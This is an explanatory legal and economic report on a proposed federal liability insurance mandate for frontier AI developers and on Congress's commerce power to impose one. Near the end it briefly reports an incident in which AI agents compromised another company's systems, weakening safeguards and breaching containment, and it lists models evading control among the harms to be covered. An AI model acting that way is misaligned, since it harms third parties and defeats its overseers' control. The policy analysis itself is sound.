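# Mandatory federal liability insurance for frontier AI developers and its constitutional basis

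## Why an insurance mandate is proposed, and where Congress gets its powers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains or controls the most capable general-purpose AI models. An insurance mandate would require these companies to hold insurance, or provide other accepted proof that they can pay, for harm their systems do to other people. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favours requiring liability insurance because insurers could lose their own capital if they misjudged the risk. Congress has not enacted such a mandate.

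Whether Congress could constitutionally require this insurance depends on whether it can regulate insurance, whether it can regulate AI development, and whether it can make a company buy something. A yes on one does not settle the others. For example, health insurance is plainly a commercial product, but *The Power to Regulate Commerce* (Thomas, 2014) explains that in 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use its power over commerce to order people to buy it. The Court upheld the law under the power to tax instead.

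### What liability insurance does

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes others for harm it has caused, but not the policyholder's own losses. The premium is the price of the policy. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays itself, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. For example, if a company has a hypothetical policy with a $1 million deductible and a $50 million limit above it, and a court awards victims $80 million, the company pays the first $1 million and the insurer pays the next $50 million. The company also owes the remaining $29 million, but victims can collect all of it only if the company has the money.

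Insurance policies often have both a per-claim limit and an aggregate limit, which caps the insurer's total payments over the policy period. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million. If one data breach affects 100,000 customers and they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50 combined.

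An exclusion removes a whole kind of loss from a policy's coverage. Trout, who works at an AI insurance firm, thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These make up much of what people mean by an AI catastrophe. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. Another company takes on part of the risk in exchange for part of the premium, so that one very large claim does not bankrupt the first insurer.

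### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that people with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 just like one that costs $30,000, since either would take everything they have. They will therefore engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. They also have little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for the $70,000 that they were never going to lose. Since the parties with the least to lose are the least likely to buy cover voluntarily, the argument is for a mandate and not just for a healthy insurance market.

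Let *x* be what a firm spends on care in a year, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society does best if the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*, so it should spend on care until one more dollar removes one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and stops when one more dollar removes one dollar of its own expected loss. If *y* is a tenth of *h*, the firm stops when another dollar would still have prevented ten dollars of expected harm.

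That result applies to strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell finds the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability altogether.

Suppose that a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and that the developer would be liable for all of it. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but if courts can reach only $10 billion of the developer's assets, the developer faces only $10 million of that. If a law required it to buy $30 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $30 million a year, so $40 million in all would bear on the developer's decisions. Victims would bear the other $60 million, or taxpayers would if the government stepped in, and neither could prevent the harm.

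Insurance deters risk-taking only if the premium reflects the developer's risk. Suppose a safety measure costs $15 million a year and would halve the chance of disaster. It is well worth adopting, since it removes $50 million of expected harm. But an uninsured developer would save only $5 million by adopting it, so it would not. If an insurer can see the measure and halves the developer's $30 million premium, the developer saves another $15 million, or $20 million in total, and adopts it. If the insurer charges every developer $30 million regardless, the saving falls back to $5 million and the developer has no financial reason to adopt the measure.

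A flat premium can make things worse than no insurance. Before the mandate, a smaller accident costing $30 billion would have bankrupted this developer. After it, the insurer pays the whole bill and the developer has no financial reason to prevent the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the extreme case of Shavell's model, where the law requires full cover and insurers cannot observe care, injurers take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds a smaller effect in the same direction, since a firm that has paid its premium has less left to lose.

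The case for a mandate therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can tell a careful AI laboratory from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, are sceptical because of the record of cyber insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance also probably fails without liability behind it. If a developer never has to pay its victims, because the law has gaps or a legislature has granted a safe harbour, its insurer never has to pay either, and premiums stop tracking the risk even if the insurance is mandatory.

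Some frontier developers are not judgment-proof, at least for harms of a size that insurers can cover. Trout estimates that commercial insurance for a single company tops out at about $20 billion and considers which developers could survive a bill of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, since they might raise the money from investors, but those investors might also have fled. Those figures date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since, so a $20 billion bill would likely ruin fewer developers now.

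This complicates the standard argument, because the richest developers can pay for the same harms that insurers can, and $20 billion of cover adds little when the harm is large enough to bankrupt those developers. The $30 billion in the invented example is above Trout's ceiling. Trout still wants a mandate, but mainly for other reasons, including the race for market share and overconfidence in a young industry.

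Such laws also usually let a company with enough assets go without a policy. Under most of the statutes that Shavell examined, a party must show that its insurance and its own assets together reach the required sum, which lawyers call a financial responsibility requirement. A legislature could instead require assets alone, but that would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. In the earlier paper, Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. A firm may be able to afford a premium of about $100,000 without having several million in assets. Even an insurance requirement will exclude some firms that should operate, if they cannot raise the premium in advance.

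Three proposals address uncovered losses like the $60 million in the example. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making frontier firms jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one of them can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes mandatory government insurance for developers, with fees that rise with the risk. Each would need legislation that goes further than requiring developers to hold a policy, or a market that does not yet exist at the necessary scale.

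### Listed powers and general powers

Even if the economic case persuades Congress, it must base the mandate on a power listed in the Constitution. The federal government has only those powers, and a statute that rests on none of them is void, however sensible it may be. States, by contrast, have a general power, called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of the people in them, so a state legislature does not have to point to a clause that permits each law.

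The obvious source of power for an economic law is the commerce clause, in Article I, section 8, which lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States, and with the Indian Tribes". Those words could be read to cover only trade across a border, and for a time in the early twentieth century the Supreme Court struck down federal laws that regulated manufacturing or mining. It changed course in 1937. Since then, as Thomas recounts, it has let Congress regulate local activity, even where one person's share is trivial, if all such activity taken together affects interstate commerce. On that reasoning it upheld federal limits on how much wheat a farmer grew. Thomas counts more than 700 provisions of federal law that refer expressly to interstate or foreign commerce. Under the modern cases, Congress may regulate the channels of commerce, its instrumentalities,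 and activities that substantially affect it.

The same section of the Constitution ends with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress "make all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" its other powers. *Necessary and Proper Clause* (2006) describes it as a late addition that the Constitutional Convention hardly discussed. During ratification, opponents called it the "sweeping clause" and feared that it would let Congress do as it pleased. The Heritage Foundation's *Necessary and Proper Clause* takes it to enhance the listed powers, meaning that it gives Congress ways to carry them out but no new subjects to regulate. The clause might therefore support requiring AI developers to prove that they can pay for damage, but only if another power already lets Congress regulate the development of AI models.

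Courts give Congress wide latitude on economic statutes, which they assess under rational-basis review. In commerce cases, according to Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Source of National Police Power*, a court may strike down a law only if Congress clearly had no rational basis for finding that the activity affects interstate commerce, or if the means it chose have no reasonable connection to its ends. The volume of commerce does not matter. In *Gonzales v. Raich*, the 2005 case on medical marijuana, the Supreme Court called its task modest because it had to decide only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that the activity substantially affected interstate commerce, not whether it did in fact.

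The economists' disagreement over an AI insurance mandate therefore matters a great deal in Congress but rather little in court. A developer that sued would have to show that no reasonable legislator could have expected the mandate to help, so proving that insurers are bad at judging AI risk would not be enough. Shavell's two papers alone are probably enough to show that a reasonable legislator could have expected it to help.

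The Court defers to Congress's judgments about facts and means, but it still decides for itself whether a law regulates the right sort of thing. It found that a law did not in 1995, when Congress had banned carrying guns near schools, and in 2012, when Congress had tried to regulate people who had not bought health insurance.

Car insurance is the usual comparison because Americans are used to being required to buy it. Most states already required it when Shavell wrote in 1986. These state laws rest on the police power, so a state doesn't have to show that driving affects interstate commerce. A challenger has to show that something in the Constitution forbids the law. In *Ex parte Poresky* (1933), the challenger contested a Massachusetts statute that made liability insurance a condition of registering a car and getting its licence plates. He relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects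 people against unfair treatment by the states, and the Supreme Court found the claim "clearly without merit", in the words of Justia's case summary. Even if Congress copied the Massachusetts condition almost word for word for AI developers, it would still have to name the clause in Article I that allows it.

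## What an insurance mandate for AI developers would require

A law that required AI developers to carry liability insurance without setting terms would achieve little, because a $1 million policy that excluded cyberattacks would satisfy it. Congress would have to specify which developers must insure, which harms the policy must cover, how much coverage is required, and what happens to developers that don't comply. Some of these choices would also determine which constitutional objections a developer could raise.

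The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already contains much of the text an insurance mandate would need, although it does not require insurance. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Its LegiScan page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party, and the bill was still in committee in September.

### The parts of a mandate

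Drafters use thresholds to single out the developers that might cause a catastrophe, because most companies that build AI products never could. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if, with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It is "very large" if its revenue reached $5 billion and its spending reached $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier.

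The top threshold would suit an insurance mandate poorly. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $2 billion would not count as very large, yet on Shavell's reasoning a mandate is most needed for firms with few assets. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover it. Constitutionally, it matters more that the duty falls only on companies that have chosen to train or sell frontier models. That makes it a conditional mandate, unlike the health insurance requirement in the 2012 Supreme Court case, which applied to people who had simply not bought a policy. The bill's definitions also mention "interstate or foreign commerce" repeatedly, because its drafters are relying on the commerce clause.

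The statute must also specify which harms it covers. The FRONTIER Act covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for legislators with thresholds of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, measured per event or over any 12 months. Suppose attackers used one AI model for 400 separate attacks in a year, each destroying $5 million of equipment. The $2 billion total would meet the institute's threshold, but each attack would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's.

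A mandate built on either definition would leave smaller harms to voluntary insurance. It would also have to forbid exclusions, or insurers could sell developers a policy that met the minimum amount but didn't cover the failure of critical infrastructure. If the mandate covers harm from text that a model produces, developers can raise the constitutional objection that it burdens speech. If, like the House bill, it covers models that a developer only uses internally, the connection to interstate commerce is less obvious than for a model on sale.

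Congress could write the minimum coverage into the statute or let an agency set it. A fixed sum would soon be out of date. An agency could adjust the sum, but Congress has to give agencies a standard to follow when it delegates, so the statute would need one such as "the most that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms". The FRONTIER Act delegates control of its own thresholds in this way. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them but not lower them, and would have to aim to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others.

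Besides an insurance policy, the law could accept other proof that a developer can pay. Under a surety bond, another firm promises to pay and then recovers the money from the developer. A parent company could give a guarantee, or a rich developer could point to its own assets. Accepting assets is constitutionally safer, because a developer that can comply without buying anything would have little basis to object to a compelled purchase. But if Alphabet could comply by filing its accounts, no insurer would check how safely it builds its models, and that check is a large part of what Weil wants from a mandate. To keep it, the law would probably have to make rich developers buy a policy too, which carries more legal risk.

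An insurance mandate would require someone to confirm that each developer is insured and that its insurer could pay claims. The House bill would already bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement with the Under Secretary, so the developer could attach an insurance certificate to that statement. State regulators currently check insurers' finances. Congress could use their work if the states agreed, but the Constitution limits its power to order state officials to act, so a mandate that depended on compelling their help would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

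The law also needs to say when an insurer must reassess a developer. Commercial policies usually run for a year, and a model can change a lot in that time. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If an insurer could cancel the policy at that point, and the developer then had to stop work, a private company would in effect be deciding who may do business, and developers could object that Congress had delegated public power to a private firm. A notice period and a right of appeal to a public official would weaken that objection.

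The penalty for a lapse has to exceed what the developer saves by not insuring. The bill's penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer facing the $30 million premium in the earlier invented example would save money by paying the fine, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. For most other violations the bill allows up to $1 million a day, which would be enough. The form of the penalty also matters constitutionally. A rule that no company may train a frontier model without cover is a condition on an activity, while a payment collected from companies that lack cover might count as a tax. The Supreme Court upheld the health care law on that ground in 2012.

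Finally, the statute has to determine who bears losses above the policy limit. It could leave victims to collect what they can, charge other developers, or have the government pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that societal-scale risks may need a mutual insurer owned by developers, catastrophe bonds or government backstops, and Trout has proposed a scheme modelled on nuclear insurance. A developer charged for a rival's accident may claim that the government has unconstitutionally taken its property, and victims may claim the same if Congress caps what they can recover. A federal payment would rest on Congress's power to spend.

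### Weil's plan to replace auditors with insurers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote his July 2026 proposal as an alternative to independent verification organisations, the licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. Gillian Hadfield developed the general idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. The nonprofit Fathom turned Dean Ball's version into model legislation. Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully shielding them.

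Weil objects that the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies issuing securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a good rating, and he expects developers to shop for lenient verifiers in the same way. A legal shield makes this worse. California's SB 813, as he describes it, offered developers protection from tort claims if they met a private body's standards, which gives them little reason to do anything beyond what those standards require. The government could revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but it would need the expertise to second-guess them, and its lack of that expertise was the reason for using private verifiers.

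Weil's opponents cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for over a century and now takes its fees from manufacturers. Weil replies that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed its founding in 1894. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so they insist on safe ones. Customers put much less pressure on an AI developer if the harm falls on strangers. Weil therefore prefers the model of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles and whose ratings are useful to them only if accurate.

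Under Trout's plan, the insurer would take over the verifier's job. It could hire the same specialists or pay an outside evaluator, and it would attach safety conditions to the policy. Because it could lose money for as long as the policy ran, it would keep monitoring the developer. Trout adds that insurance is a mature industry whose regulation is "more or less a solved problem", and he thinks the alternatives would recreate what insurance already provides.

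The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers followed ordinary rules on solvency and conduct. Weil says neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. The claim is mostly convincing for solvency. But he wants the minimum to vary with circumstances, and to set a higher minimum for some kinds of models, officials need some idea of how much damage each kind could do.

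Weil limits the plan to the "insurable layer", his term for the harms that private capital can pay for. Beyond it, the insurer has the same problem as Shavell's under-funded firm. An insurer with $20 billion loses everything in a $20 billion disaster and no more in a $2 trillion one, so the larger disaster hardly affects the price it charges. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable in court for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks. He would also leave developers paying part of each loss, which reduces moral hazard, and require insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

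Insurers have almost no loss history from which to price frontier AI. Weil answers that they insured satellites without such a history, and that in 1957 they formed pools to cover reactors that had never melted down. They could set premiums by the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and the way the developer releases its models, and charge extra where the evidence was thin. This shows that insurers may be willing to sell coverage, but it is weaker evidence that careful developers would pay less than careless ones, because an uncertainty charge that every developer pays acts as a flat premium. Weil expects developers to reduce the charge by making their systems easier to evaluate, which works only if the evaluations are good enough for insurers to trust.

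Weil also expects critics to say that AI changes too fast for insurance. He points out that commercial policies cover a company's operations as a whole, and insurers adjust the price as those operations change. Workers' compensation insurers, for example, charge based on estimated payroll and correct the bill at the end of the year. An AI insurer would reassess the developer for a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those already evaluated, while the existing policy would cover routine updates. This seems a good answer, provided that the developer has to report the change before acting.

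Weil says that companies raising tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to their risks. If a developer can't afford the premium, he thinks it should slow down or change direction. That follows if the premium roughly matches the risk, but if an insurer overcharges because it doesn't understand the technology, the mandate stops safe projects too.

Weil considers extreme risks the hardest objection. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for an AI disaster of that size. He suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear operators do. He also suggests a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, which has a $100 billion annual cap that Congress could change. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect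 the catastrophe that almost happened. Insuring the losses that private insurers can cover would also reduce extreme risk somewhat, since better containment and monitoring prevent both ordinary losses and extreme ones. His example is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged its own agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Weil says the failures involved, weakened safeguards and breached containment, are the same ones that would lead to the gravest outcomes.

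### Adding insurance to the FRONTIER Act

Weil says that connecting verification to insurance would require only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, since the bill already has licensed verifiers, federal oversight and audit duties. He is right that the bill already contains much of what is needed. It would also require developers to disclose information that an insurer would want. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

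But the amendment would have to reverse some of the bill's rules. The bill gives a licensed verifier immunity from all claims for loss relating to a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Weil wants nearly the opposite, with insurers paying for catastrophes and being liable for false assessments. Read literally, the immunity might let an insurer licensed as a verifier refuse to pay on its own policy.

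The bill's independence rules pose a similar problem. A large developer may not use an auditor for its yearly audit if either has a financial interest in the other, and verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. An insurer that stands to lose billions if the developer makes a mistake arguably has such an interest. These rules are a sensible way to keep auditors from being too friendly to developers, but Weil's plan relies on the insurer's financial interest to keep it honest. Congress would therefore need a separate definition of independence for insurers.

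The bill better matches Weil's demand for public oversight of extreme risks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would generally lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators up to ten years in prison. An insurer could therefore cover the losses it can pay for, while a public official could stop the work altogether.

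### The three-tier proposal

*Reinsuring AI* (April 2025) proposes giving the government more of the financial risk than Weil's basic plan does. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance. The industry would run a pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The proposal draws on nuclear, terrorism, crop, flood and medical malpractice insurance.

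To illustrate with invented figures, the pool might pay a $20 million claim over a faulty medical chatbot, since such claims would come in every year, while a developer's own insurer might pay for a $3 billion cyberattack. If an attack caused $60 billion of damage and the private policy covered only the first $10 billion, the government would cover the other $50 billion. Victims would recover much more than under a mandate without government coverage above the private limit.

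The effect on safety depends on what the government charges for federal reinsurance. If it is free, or costs every developer the same, developers have no financial reason to prevent the last $50 billion of damage. *Reinsuring AI* proposes adaptive eligibility criteria as a form of oversight, so the government could presumably refuse to cover developers that failed safety standards. But refusing coverage would hurt victims as well as the developer, and after a disaster politicians might decide to compensate the victims anyway.

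The proposal's three tiers also need different legal support. Congress can offer federally funded reinsurance and attach conditions to it, as it does with other benefits. Requiring developers to buy the underlying private policy is regulation, so it needs the commerce clause or another power. A fully voluntary version would be easier to defend in court, but the developers least able to pay would be the most likely to stay out.

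### Why insurance needs liability

If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and no court would make the developer pay, the developer's insurer owes nothing, however high the policy limit. The hospital might have its own insurance, but that wouldn't give the developer a reason to be careful.

Weak liability also lowers the premium. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *q* the chance that a court would hold the developer liable for it, and *L* the amount of cover. If the disaster is large enough to use up the policy, a fair premium is *p × q × L*. The earlier example assumed that liability was certain (*q* = 1), so a 0.1% risk with $30 billion of cover gave a premium of $30 million. If victims would win only one case in five, the fair premium falls to $6 million. Halving the risk then saves the developer $4 million ($3 million in premium and $1 million in its own expected losses)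 instead of $20 million, so the $15 million safety measure is no longer worth adopting.

Contracts can also weaken the incentive. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider's new commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A stranger harmed by the AI has not signed those terms and can still sue the developer. But if the developer can recover the money from its customer, its insurer may lose little, and the loss falls on a business that cannot inspect or retrain the model. A mandate on developers would therefore work better with a ban on such terms.

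### Where liability stands

Claims for injury and damage in the United States mostly fall under state tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm. Its application to AI is still largely untested. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead. That ruling did not require the developer to pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Responsibility is also harder to assign because what an agent does depends partly on its users' instructions.

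If Congress has power over a subject, it can create a federal right to sue, and it can abolish state claims because valid federal law overrides state law. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick, and immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure a carrot. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers uses both powers by replacing state claims against them with a narrow federal one. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would block certain state claims against developers over errors that arise when professionals use AI in their work. Immunity of this kind reduces what a developer's insurer could have to pay.

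The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would expand liability. Victims could sue in federal court if a developer carelessly designed an AI system, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer had taken all possible care. For a design defect, though, they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is hard to do from outside an AI laboratory. States could still adopt stronger protections. The bill reaches far beyond frontier developers, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's copy defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own use or someone else's.

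The AI LEAD Act does not require insurance, but if a developer is insolvent, a court could make the company that used the AI system pay instead. This gives victims someone else to sue and gives business customers a reason to avoid financially weak developers. But a hospital or small firm cannot easily judge a developer's finances or models, and may be unable to pay a catastrophic claim. An insurance requirement would make the developer bear the cost before an accident happens.

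The Future of Life Institute's model bill focuses more narrowly on frontier developers. If a model caused harm above the bill's thresholds, its developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. All the frontier developers involved in making the model would be jointly liable, and a victim could recover the whole sum from any of them. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by later versions. The bill would void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability. These rules would push *q* in the formula above towards 1 for catastrophic harm. But the institute's summary lists no insurance requirement among the bill's key provisions, and strict liability does not help victims collect from a bankrupt developer, so the bill and Weil's mandate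 would work better together.

Other proposals would expand liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft includes negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are the people who most need a developer's insurance, because they have no contract with the developer. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

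Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to apply the federal computer crime statute to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Insurance could pay the civil damages but could not protect anyone from prison.

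The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee not to exempt AI laboratories from liability. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him as saying that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also favours existing liability law, but legal experts doubt it is strong enough. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats suits under existing law as one of the main near-term routes to compensation, partly because Congress is moving slowly.

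A supporter of mandatory insurance could tell Bessent that liability deters only companies that can pay, and that most companies arrange to pay through insurance. But a mandate would be a new rule, and President Trump has suggested, during Senate talks about requiring developers to show that they take reasonable care, that he would not sign a bill that sets new rules for AI. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes a version of that requirement in which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors. The story mentions no right for victims to sue. Without one, the duty might improve safety but would give liability insurers little to cover. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

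In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require testing, independent evaluation and security programmes, and would let the government block dangerous models with a judge's approval. The AFP report on the bill in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, mentions no insurance requirement.

States are expanding AI liability too, but mostly for narrower harms. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, a survey written for insurance professionals, groups the bills under eight subjects, which include deepfakes, AI companions and health care but not compulsory insurance. A state mandate might also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risk. A plain duty to hold a policy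 would probably survive, since the Act doesn't list insurance. A mandate that made the insurer assess the developer's safety practices, as Weil's does, would look much more like outside auditing.

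## How insurance came to count as interstate commerce, 1869 to 1944

A federal mandate for AI developers would have to regulate insurers too, since Congress would want to forbid certain exclusions and limit an insurer's right to cancel. For 75 years, it was doubtful that Congress could do either. Starting in 1869, the Supreme Court repeatedly held that insurance was not commerce, so the states regulated it and Congress mostly stayed out. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the Court held 4–3 that an insurer doing much of its business across state lines is engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate.

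### Paul v. Virginia

The old rule came from *Paul v. Virginia*, an 1869 U.S. Supreme Court case about a licensing law. In 1866 Virginia required insurers from other states to obtain a licence before doing business there. To get one, an insurer had to deposit $30,000 to $50,000 in bonds with the state treasurer, depending on its capital. Virginia's own insurers deposited nothing. The state's lawyers said the deposit would secure the insurers' taxes and protect policyholders, so it was an early financial responsibility requirement, though it applied to insurers, not their customers.

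Samuel Paul, a Virginian who represented several New York fire insurers, offered to meet every condition except the deposit. Virginia refused him a licence, he sold a policy anyway, and a court in Petersburg fined him $50. His lawyers argued that insurance was commerce among the states, which Virginia had no right to burden. They described it as an exchange of money for a promise to cover losses, and compared a policy to a bill of exchange, a written payment order that merchants bought and sold. A policy promised payment only under certain conditions, while a bill promised it absolutely, but they said merchants needed both. Virginia's lawyers answered that insuring a house or a shop window might be convenient, even necessary, but was not commerce.

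Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, sided with Virginia. He accepted that corporations could engage in commerce, as the East India Company had, but he did not consider fire insurance to be commerce. He reasoned that a policy was a personal contract between two parties, not a commodity that someone could ship to another state and sell. It took effect only when the agent delivered it in Virginia, so it was a local transaction under Virginia law. Field also rejected Paul's other argument, that Virginia had denied the New York companies the privileges it gave its own citizens, because corporations were not citizens for that purpose.

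Open Casebook's *Paul v. Virginia* says it is a little muddled whether Field meant that insurance can never be commerce or only that this sale wasn't interstate, and leans towards the first reading. The difference mattered to insurers because, on the second reading, a company that approved and mailed its policies from New York might still have been engaged in interstate commerce.

Paul's case did not involve an act of Congress. The commerce clause gives Congress power over interstate commerce, but courts also read it as implicitly limiting how states may treat that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. The insurers wanted their business to count as commerce because they would then have escaped much of state law, and no federal law existed to replace it. In 1944, Justice Robert Jackson thought the practical choice had been between state regulation and none. This helps explain why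 the Court kept Field's rule for so long, but it is also a reason not to treat the rule as defining the limits of Congress's own power.

### The rule grows

In *Hooper v. California* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court held that marine insurance was not interstate commerce either. California had made it a crime to obtain a policy for a resident from an out-of-state insurer that had not filed a bond. Hooper, the San Francisco agent of a New York brokerage, supplied a policy from a Boston company on a vessel called the *Alliance*, and a court fined him $5. He argued that marine insurance was interstate commerce even if insurance on houses was not.

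Justice Edward White saw no difference between insurance against fire and insurance against "the perils of the sea". Field had written that issuing a policy was not a transaction of commerce, and White broadened this to "The business of insurance is not commerce." He worried that if the federal power covered every contract incidental to trade, it would extend to all mercantile activity and prevent the states from regulating many purely domestic contracts. That worry makes sense only if Congress and the states cannot both regulate the same subject. Three justices dissented, but Justice John Marshall Harlan's objection was that California had interfered with people's liberty to pursue an ordinary calling.

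New York Life tested the rule again in 1913, in *New York Life Insurance Co. v. Deer Lodge County*. The company sued to recover $209.79 in tax it had paid under protest to a Montana county. Its lawyers described a business run from New York by mail. The company had about $10 million of insurance in force in Montana, but its head office decided on every application and sent out every policy. It had also lent Montana policyholders $432,878, after considering each loan application in New York. These facts made a good case for an exception if *Paul* had concerned only a local sale.

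The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make one. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that insurance contracts were "not commerce at all, neither state nor interstate". He reasoned that a large number of transactions made the business bigger without changing its nature, and that using the mail did not make it commerce, since people could also sell land by mail. He also emphasized that states had relied on the rule for more than 45 years in writing their laws. Two justices dissented.

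Many in Congress concluded that it had no power to regulate insurance. According to the 1944 dissents, President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress in 1904 and 1905 to consider federal supervision, and the judiciary committees of both houses then reported that it would be unconstitutional. The House committee thought the question had "passed beyond the realm of argument". Between 1907 and 1933 members proposed several constitutional amendments to give Congress the power, but none passed. Jackson pointed out, however, that the Court had never explicitly denied that Congress already had it.

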